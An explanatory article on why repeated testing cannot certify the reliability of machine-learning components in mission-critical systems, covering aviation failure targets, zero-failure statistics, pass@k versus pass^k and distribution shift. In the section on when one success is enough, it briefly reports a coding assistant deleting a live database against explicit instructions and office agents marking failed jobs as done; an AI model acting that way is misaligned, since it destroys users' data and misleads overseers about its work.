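# Guarding machine-learning components in mission-critical systems, and why repeated testing cannot certify their success rate

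## How reliable must a mission-critical system be?

A mission-critical system is one whose failure can kill people, end the mission, or cause some other irreversible loss. Examples include airliner flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and the software that steers a driverless car. Engineers now use machine-learning components in such systems. These components get their behaviour from training on data, while older ones follow rules written by an engineer. A machine-learning component can pass a long series of trials and still fail too often for the job, so engineers restrict where it may operate, check its outputs with a separate guard, and keep a simpler fallback ready to take over. How much protection a system needs depends on how often it may fail, which in the strictest fields is about once in a billion hours.

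*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a camera-based aircraft landing system from the autonomous-flight company Xwing. A camera sends each image to a neural network, a program whose millions of internal numbers (its parameters) come from training. The network marks the four corners of the runway. Ordinary geometry software then uses the corners and the camera's calibration to compute where the aircraft is and which way it points. A tracker follows the corners from frame to frame, and a health monitor checks that they form a plausible runway and that the estimated position has not jumped. The guidance system compares the result with satellite navigation and the airport's radio landing beams, then sends commands to the flight controls, so the network never moves a control surface directly.

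According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the avionics company Daedalean flight-tested this kind of neural-network landing guidance for small aircraft. From several kilometres out, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) that an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres.

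Suppose the training images included few snowy runways, and the network learned to look for dark tarmac. In the vocabulary that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take from dependability engineering, that flaw is a **fault**. It can sit in the network all summer without consequence. One winter morning the network places the corners on a ploughed taxiway, and the wrong coordinates are an **error**, an incorrect value inside the system. If the health monitor rejects them and the aircraft lands on its other instruments, the landing system has not failed. A **failure** occurs when the system as a whole departs from the behaviour people specified or expected, for instance by steering towards the taxiway. The terms nest: the network, taken alone, failed as soon as it put out the wrong corners, and the failure of a part is a fault in the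 whole. (Aviation documents use one of these words differently. For the FAA an "error" is a mistake by a crew member, mechanic or developer.)

A **hazard** is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, such as an aircraft descending low and out of line with the runway. **Risk** combines how bad the harm is with how often it happens. Engineers can't make a crash much less severe, so in practice they reduce the risk by limiting how often crashes happen.

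### Per hour, per demand, per mission

The right unit for that limit depends on how the system does its work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, match the common measures to their uses:

- A failure rate, per hour or per mile, suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, such as a flight-control computer.
- The probability of failure on demand suits a protection system that waits for trouble, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. It is the chance that the system fails on one occasion when something calls on it.
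- The probability of surviving a mission suits a task with a natural length, such as a flight.
- Availability, the share of time in which the system delivers its service, suits a telephone switch or an airline's booking system. One air-traffic-control computer in the United States had an allowance of about three seconds of outage a year.

Averaging a failure rate over the whole flight can hide danger. The runway detector works only during the approach. If it fails once in 10,000 approaches and every flight lasts ten hours, averaging gives one failure in 100,000 hours, which looks ten times better even though the aircraft is no safer. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular that explains the agency's safety rule for large aircraft, closes this loophole. If a failure can occur only in certain phases of flight, the manufacturer has to calculate its rate per flight, then divide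 by one hour to get an hourly figure, however long the flight is.

Converting a mission target into a target for each computation shows how strict these numbers are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the formula. If a program handles K inputs per hour for t hours, and fails on each input with a small constant probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

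P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt),

which for tiny values is simply K × p × t. Take a requirement of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, for a ten-hour mission, and a controller that reads ten inputs a second. The mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the program may fail on no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them. The formula treats inputs as separate draws, which fits a camera badly: consecutive frames look almost alike, and a view that defeats the network once will probably defeat it many times in a row. Accuracy per image therefore does not translate directly into failures per approach.

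### Where the targets come from

Civil aviation ties the permitted frequency to the severity of the outcome. For large transport aeroplanes the FAA uses these limits, each of them meant as an order of magnitude:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, a little more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
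| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ |

The last number, 10⁻⁹ per hour, comes from rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed its systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

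The figure also fits the rule's wording, that a catastrophic failure should not occur in the entire life of all aeroplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about an hour and a half each, which again leads to roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one-in-ten chance of ever having a given catastrophic failure. That requirement is not excessive, because each aircraft has many critical systems.

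Meeting the numerical reliability requirement is not enough for approval. The system must also be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and a low calculated probability does not count if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

How reliable the runway network must be depends on the rest of the system. In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues class "runway not detected" as major and allow it once in 10,000 approaches. This rate is tolerable because other instruments and monitors stand between the network and the controls. By the FAA's conversion it is 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times looser than the table above permits, though the table is for transport aeroplanes and Xwing's fleet consists of small Cessnas. A missing runway is also easier to handle, since the system can detect that it has no answer. The same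 analysis limits a wrong latitude to 10⁻⁷ per approach and a wrong pitch angle to 10⁻⁹. A network that confidently marks the wrong strip of tarmac could contribute to a wrong latitude, so a failure rate for the detector means little unless it specifies the type of failure.

Industrial plants, railways and machinery mostly use IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for electronic safety systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The demand figures below appear in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), and a poster by the instrument maker PR electronics lists them with the hourly figures.

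| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Factor by which the function cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The two middle columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they describe about the same danger for a function called on once a year. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the HSE, draws the line between "low demand" and "high demand" at that rate. Anyone who plans to have a person catch the machine's mistakes can compare these figures with the HSE's assumption that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care.

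Cars are naturally judged against human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles in the United States. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours, so human drivers have about 3 × 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per hour. A tenfold improvement would reduce that to 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but this might not satisfy the public. Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, said that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible. That would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is comparable to airliners or better.

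The human driver's figure covers fatal crashes from any cause, while the aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to just one of an assumed hundred failure conditions. Together, those conditions give an airliner's systems an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is only about three times stricter than what human drivers already achieve. Requiring 10⁻⁹ for a whole car is therefore much stricter than the aviation rule, though requiring it for a single component may be about as strict.

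### Written behaviour and learned behaviour

Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but software does not wear out. As Butler and Finelli put it, a program's faults are present from the start, and chance enters only through the inputs it receives. Engineers also cannot interpolate between software tests. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 11 correctly may still crash on 10. Littlewood and Strigini trace software failures to particular, non-obvious combinations of events, with no equivalent of an excessive load to watch for. They also note that the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ excludes software faults.

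Testing alone cannot fill that gap, since Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that directly demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 115,000 years of operation. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and remove mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The work must be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are worse. Under DO-178C, the software standard for civil aircraft, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results, and show that all the code has a purpose. Reviewers can then check why the program behaves as it does. The record is encouraging, since fatal accident rates in commercial aviation come within a factor of 10 to 100 of the 10⁻⁹ target, according to Valentin and colleagues.

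A learned component breaks the chain at its first link because no engineer derived the network's parameters from a requirement or from physics. Durand and colleagues explain that nobody can reconstruct this link afterwards because there are millions of parameters, different subsets of them act on different images, and the intermediate quantities they compute have no readable meaning. A reviewer can inspect every line of the code that runs the network and learn almost nothing about when it will miss a runway. The remaining evidence is usually a score on images held back from training. Valentin and colleagues point out that such a score does not readily distinguish a network that has learned the geometry of runways from one that relies on incidental features of the images.

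Engineers disagree about what to do next. Durand and colleagues treat the network as a black box and judge it by performance, as one would qualify hardware. They estimate its failure probability across the whole range of intended conditions by concentrating simulated tests where failure is most likely. In a worked example, which they deliberately stopped early, the estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, nearly sixty times the limit of 10⁻⁴. Valentin and colleagues examine part of the network's internal workings. They split its internal signals into 512 recurring patterns and found that the output depends almost entirely on those that follow runway structure, rather than those that follow haze, lighting or colour. This is evidence about how the network works, but they present it as a necessary condition for trusting the network and consider a full account out of reach.

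Bloomfield and Rushby draw the more radical conclusion. Engineers have three broad strategies for building dependable systems, and learned components change the balance among them:

- **Fault avoidance** keeps faults out through careful design and checking. It is the main strategy for conventional critical software.
- **Fault tolerance** accepts that faults remain, and catches the resulting errors before they become failures. The health monitor that rejects a misplaced runway is an example.
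- **Failure management** accepts that some failures will occur and steers them towards a safe outcome, as when a faulty train comes to a halt.

Fault avoidance depends on understanding the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for machine learning. They therefore rely mostly on fault tolerance, in which simpler parts that engineers do understand monitor the learned one. They concede a serious difficulty, which is that a guard on a driverless car must locate the other cars and may need machine learning to do so. Some trust in learned parts is then hard to avoid, and the practical question is how little of it a design needs.

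Whichever strategy a developer relies on, a regulator or owner must be able to examine the reasoning. Developers usually present it as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the landing system, the top claim might be that it will not steer an aircraft off the runway more often than the target allows. Narrower claims about the network, the health monitor and the other instruments would support that claim, each based on tests, analysis or operating records.

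## What does a pass rate from a thousand trials show?

Suppose engineers fly 1,000 approaches with the runway network and score each one as a success or a failure. They want to know the failure rate over every approach the system will ever fly, but from this sample they can only calculate a range for it. Safety depends on the top of the range, which is the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced the score. The usual standard is 95% confidence, meaning that the method sets this limit too low in at most one such 1,000-approach test in twenty.

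The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, that one outcome does not affect the next, and that nobody changes the component during testing. It also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and the next section explains why they often do not.

### One, 999 or 1,000 successes

One success in 1,000 trials proves that the component can do the task, but its success rate could be anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. At the lower rate, the chance of getting at least one success in 1,000 trials would be 2.5%, and at the upper rate, the chance of getting no more than one would also be 2.5%.

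With 999 successes, the observed failure rate is 0.1%, but the true rate may still be 0.47%. Only the upper limit matters for safety here, so the whole 5% allowance for error goes to that side. If p is the failure rate and n the number of trials, the chance of at most one failure is

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1),

and for 1,000 trials this drops to 5% when p reaches 0.0047.

With 1,000 successes, the true failure rate may still be 0.3%. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

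p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It also applies to continuous operation, where after t hours without a failure, the failure rate may still be as high as 3/t per hour.

So after a thousand trials without a miss, the network's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as one runway in 333. That is 30 times the limit from the hazard analysis described earlier, which allowed one miss in 10,000 approaches.

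Components of very different quality can also get a perfect score. One that fails once in 1,000 uses would get through 1,000 trials without a failure 37% of the time. One that fails once in a million uses would do so 99.9% of the time, and one that fails once in a billion almost always would. A perfect score is therefore less than three times as likely from the best of these components as from the worst, and it is practically useless for telling one in a million from one in a billion.

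Reversing the formula gives the number of failure-free trials that a target needs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed, at 95% | Time at one trial a second | Time at one trial every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | 5 weeks | 57 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | 95 years | 57,000 years |

Human drivers in the United States have roughly ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that its rate is no higher.

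These tests are also hard to pass. A component that only just meets the 10⁻³ target has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail only about once in 28,000 trials, 28 times less often than the target allows.

### From one use to many

A component that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of succeeding on every one of 1,000 uses. For a 95% chance of 1,000 successes in a row, the failure rate has to be about one in 20,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 58,000 failure-free trials.

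This calculation again treats the uses as independent. Suppose the network always misses the runway at one airport in a thousand and never misses anywhere else. Its average success rate across all airports is 99.9%, but an aircraft based at an ordinary airport could fly 1,000 local approaches without a miss, while one based at the bad airport would miss every time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result. If repeated trials share some hidden condition that changes their chance of success, a run of k successes is at least as likely as the independent formula predicts from the same average. Long runs of successes become more common because the failures are concentrated under certain conditions.

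### Success at least once and success every time

Evaluators use two measures of how well AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software, do over repeated tries. **Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds. **Pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k became standard for code generation, where tests can pick out a correct program. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work in which customers need the agent to succeed consistently.

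If each try succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k = s^k.

The two measures diverge quickly as the number of tries grows. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of tries. In three tries, its chance of succeeding every time is 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is 98%.

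Evaluators do not know s, so they estimate both measures from n recorded tries, of which c succeeded. They imagine drawing every possible group of k tries from the record and count the groups that qualify. Writing C(n, k) for the number of such groups, the estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k).

Both estimates are right on average, but they can mislead when k is close to n. With one success in 1,000 tries, the estimate of pass@100 is a sensible 10%. The estimate of pass@1000 is 100%, because the only possible group of 1,000 tries is the whole record, which contains a success. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a new set of 1,000 tries has only a 63% chance of containing at least one success. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly warn that the usual estimate of statistical error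 is zero when every try succeeds, even though the true success rate may be below 100%.

An average success rate can hide large differences in consistency. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An automatic checker compared the final state of the business records with the correct one. These are the results for four of the models:

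| Model | Average success per try | Tasks it passed at least once in 20 | Tasks it passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average. Kimi-K3 passed nearly every task at least once, but Astra passed all 20 trials on more than three times as many tasks. Published pass^20 figures can be higher than those in the last column because Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.36 instead of zero. By that method GPT-5.4 gets 31%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are weak evidence about any single task, since by the zero-failure formula its failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

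Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks can have the same average pass rate as one that fails unpredictably. The difference matters because people can take over the failing tasks if they can identify them, but cannot do so if the failures are random.

Repeating a task also does not make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. With M tasks and N tries at each, the variance of the average is

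(τ² + w/N)/M,

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks and w is the average variance of a single try. More tries shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 tries each, treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025. The correct figure was 0.073, nearly three times as large. In the same way, 1,000 approaches to one runway give a good estimate for that runway and a poor one for runways in general.

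### When one success is enough

For some jobs, one success in 1,000 tries is enough. A reliable checker must be able to recognise the success, and the failed attempts must do no harm.

The search for mathematical proofs meets both conditions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to ten open problems, found by an internal version of the company's Astra model. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, and a correct proof remains correct however many attempts failed before it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. The ten proofs therefore show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds, which a mathematician who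 wants the theorems does not need to know.

The rate still determines how many tries are needed. If one try in 1,000 succeeds, it takes 2,995 tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success. This matches the number in the zero-failure table because the algebra is the same.

When successes are rare, the checker must also be very accurate. If one try in 1,000 succeeds and the checker wrongly accepts one failed try in 1,000, about half of the accepted results will be wrong. Lean is strict enough for this use, but many everyday checks are not. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed tries. In 81% of them, the agent changed at least one record and then marked the job as done, so anyone who looked only for those signs would have accepted these failures. A checker can also reject correct results. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all 100 tries at a task, the cause is more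 often a broken task than an incapable model.

Office tasks also fail the harmlessness condition, since the agent left unwanted changes in 43% of the same failed tries. Rabanser and colleagues cite a worse case from July 2025, when a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A landing system fails that condition completely, because a crew cannot try again after a crash. For mission-critical work the relevant measure is pass^k, where k is the number of times the system will be used over its life.

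### How long a life test would take

Butler and Finelli worked out what the strictest targets would mean for a life test, in which engineers run copies of a system under real conditions and wait for failures. Their requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. If n copies run at once, and engineers replace any that fail, the expected time until r failures have occurred is

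(average time to failure) × r/n.

For the first failure alone, this gives:

| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. The requirement is ten times stricter than the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but even at the aviation figure, a test with ten copies would take more than 11,000 years.

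A test that stops at the first failure is also weak. Suppose engineers want to distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that fails ten times as often, and they accept a 5% risk of rejecting the good one. If they stop at the first failure, they will accept the bad system more than half the time. Waiting for a third failure reduces the chance of accepting the bad system to about 1%, but is expected to take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

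### Why fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough

Developers normally repair a program after each failure, and it improves. A **reliability growth model** fits a curve to that improvement and extends it, so that a team can estimate the failure rate of the latest version without testing it from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier NASA experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input after 23 repairs in total.

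Each of the twenty-three bugs has to cause a failure before anyone can find and repair it this way. Each bug on the curve is about four times as rare as the one before, so it takes about four times as long to appear. The twenty-third would show up once in roughly 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data, which nobody can check.

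Test records from real projects follow the same pattern. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command-and-control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and fixing them helps a great deal, while later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In data from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

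A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be arbitrarily bad. Growth models mostly assume perfect repairs or average out the setbacks. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to using them for safety-critical software, whatever the reliability target. He proposes, conservatively, treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair. A team that scores 999 out of 1,000 and fixes the one failure would have to start again from zero. The case for restarting is at least as strong for a neural network, because retraining it to handle one image can change its output on others.

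### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple result for what engineers can conclude when a program has worked for t₀ hours without failing since its last repair. They assume that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate, λ per hour.

1. At a given rate λ, the chance of surviving t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀).
2. Someone with no prior knowledge might treat all rates as equally plausible at the start. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then weights each rate by the chance it gave of the clean run. Scaled so that the total probability is one, the weight is t₀e^(−λt₀).
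3. At a given rate, the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all rates, with those weights, gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. It has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours and a 99% chance of surviving the next ten. Someone who starts with no other evidence would have to observe a billion hours of failure-free operation to conclude that a program has even odds of surviving another billion.

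Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the starting assumption rather unrealistic. It treats rates around 1,000 failures an hour as no less plausible than rates around one, which no competent developer would believe of a finished program. But the result does not depend much on this choice. The same weights put 95% of the probability on rates below 3/t₀, which matches the rule of three, and they find that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten. The exception is an engineer who begins with very strong confidence in the system, and a later section covers what could justify that confidence.

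### Where testing alone is enough

Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. Littlewood calculates that 99% confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻³ per demand takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Protection systems suit this kind of test because testers can simulate emergencies instead of waiting for real ones. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines kept the target low enough to test by barring designers from assuming a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. A plant that needs more protection has to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

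Continuous control systems are harder to test. Littlewood puts the requirement at about 46,000 failure-free hours for 99% confidence that a system averages at least 10,000 hours (little more than a year) between failures. A well-funded project could manage this by running several copies in parallel, but the failure rate it demonstrated would still be 100,000 times higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Testing could in principle verify even the strictest targets if a system acts rarely and each test runs quickly. Butler and Finelli kept their requirement of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission and supposed that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but one that handles a single input an hour would need 32 years. The time falls to 16 months at one input a day and 16 days at one a month. They warn that such cases are unusual.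 The application determines how often a system must act, systems that act less often usually do more computing on each input, and testers also need time to decide whether each answer was right.

The runway network is a fast system because it handles a stream of camera images. Engineers can treat it as a slow one if they count whole approaches, since an aircraft makes only a few a day and a bank of computers could simulate millions. The 30,000 failure-free approaches needed for a limit of one miss in 10,000 would then be feasible, provided the simulated runways are as hard to see as the real ones.

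## Why might test results not carry over to real use?

A clean run of 30,000 approaches rules out a miss rate above one in 10,000 only if five things are true:

- The test approaches are a random sample of the approaches the system will fly in service.
- The outcome of one trial does not help predict the outcome of another.
- The people or programs that score the trials recognise every failure.
- The component in service is identical to the one on test.
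- The world stays as it was during the tests.

All five can also be false for ordinary software. They are harder to check for a learned component because engineers cannot tell from its design which features of an image it relies on, so they do not know in advance which differences between test and use will matter.

### The mix of situations

The **operational profile** is the list of situations a system meets in real use, with how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, advised suppliers of the European Space Agency to generate test cases at random with the same probabilities as in that profile. The profile matters because a failure rate depends on it as much as on the component. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of all uses, and the component fails in it at a rate pᵢ, the overall failure rate is

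p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose the runway network misses one bare runway in 100,000 and one snowy runway in 100. If snow lies on the runway in one test approach in 1,000, the overall miss rate in testing is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the 10⁻⁴ limit. At a northern airport with snow on one approach in five, the same network misses about one runway in 500, which is twenty times the limit.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a wrong profile can, in theory, put the estimated failure probability anywhere between 0 and 1. Some authors believe that realistic mistakes in the profile cause only small errors, but Littlewood and Strigini think there is too little experience to know which approximations are safe. Small errors matter more when the target is strict. If testers overlook a situation that occurs once in 100,000 approaches and always makes the network fail, they underestimate the failure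 rate by 10⁻⁵. That error is negligible for a target of 10⁻³, but it is ten times the total failure rate allowed by a target of 10⁻⁶.

A new system has no record of use to work out the profile from. Engineers who know a chemical plant can often predict how its controller will be used, but predictions about human users are often wrong because people find unforeseen uses for new functions. Adding a function can also change how often people use the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini recommend logging real use after release and comparing it with the profile assumed in testing.

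### When the inputs change

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs a component receives in use and those used to train or test it. Recent experiments on simulated robot arms show how large its effect can be. The arms' controllers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, and several models succeed in about 95% of its standard runs.

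Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, changed six things about these tasks: the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting position, the image quality, the accuracy of the arm's movements and the wording of the instruction. They tested six controllers from 400 starting set-ups, applying each change alone and then all six together, at three strengths. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) covers seven controllers and a different set of disturbances, including delayed movements and distracting objects.

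| Controller | Change | Success in standard runs | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | Lighting, strongest setting | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| UniVLA | Camera position, strongest setting | 93.9% | 3.8% |
| VLA-JEPA | All six changes, mildest setting | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| PredVLA | All six changes, mildest setting | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| CogACT | LIBERO-MOR disturbances | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| AVA-VLA | LIBERO-MOR disturbances | 95.0% | 49.7% |

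The controller with the higher standard score did not always perform better under disturbance. AVA-VLA beat CogACT by one point in standard runs but lost by almost nine under disturbance. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best standard score but fell to 74% on average under disturbance and to 40% when the camera moved. The paper's explanation is that a change of lighting leaves the scene's geometry the same, while moving the camera or the robot changes how the image relates to the place the hand must reach. A runway detector tested on one type of aircraft and then mounted at a different height on another would face the same kind of change.

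A network can pass a test of each condition separately and still fail when the conditions are combined. VLA-JEPA failed in 13% of set-ups when all six mild changes were applied together, and in three quarters of those set-ups it had passed all six single-change tests. Good results in separate tests with snow, low sun and a dirty lens therefore do not show that a network can cope with all three at once. PredVLA also collapsed under the combined changes, but this is less surprising because reworded instructions alone brought its success rate close to zero.

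These experiments were run in simulation with changes the researchers chose, so the percentages do not predict how often a robot in a factory would fail. But someone in a factory may well move a camera or reword an instruction, and a score of 95% on the standard test did not show how either change would affect the robot's performance.

### Ten thousand trials from a hundred scenarios

Suppose a team simulates 100 approach scenarios, each with its own runway, weather and time of day, and flies each one 100 times without a miss. If the team applies the rule of three to all 10,000 approaches, the miss rate should be below 0.03%. But a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image. If the simulator reproduces each scenario exactly, the last 99 runs of each scenario only repeat the result of the first. The team has then tested only 100 situations, and the miss rate could be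 as high as 3%.

If gusts or camera noise make the runs differ a little, the repeats add some information. Statisticians estimate how much with the formula

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every repeat has the same outcome. For the 10,000 approaches, this gives:

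| Correlation ρ | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes nine tenths of the apparent evidence. Every run in a perfect record has the same outcome, so the team cannot estimate ρ from it, and the safe count is 100. Sawada and Kasahara allowed for this in their error ranges by treating their 40 tasks, rather than the 400 set-ups, as the independent units.

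Dependence can also arise without deliberate repetition. Littlewood and Strigini list several causes:

- A failure may corrupt the program's memory, or reveal that something had already corrupted it, and the next run starts from the same bad state. The runway system's tracker could carry a mistake forward in this way.
- Failures are more likely when the computer is overloaded, and an overload tends to last.
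- Successive inputs to a control system are nearly alike, as with the landing camera's frames, so failures come in runs.

Positive correlation between test runs makes the estimated failure probability too optimistic. To correct for this, testers can count a whole mission as a single trial, or treat a burst of failures as one event and estimate how often bursts begin. Relying on a few very long runs is also risky, because they may all happen to come from the easier kind of mission.

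### Deciding what counts as success

Software testers call the person or program that judges each trial the **oracle**. Its coverage is the probability that it flags a failed run. If an oracle with coverage c flags nothing in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(cn) instead of 3/n, so an oracle that catches half of all failures doubles the limit. This correction assumes that the oracle misses failures at random. If it cannot detect one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind.

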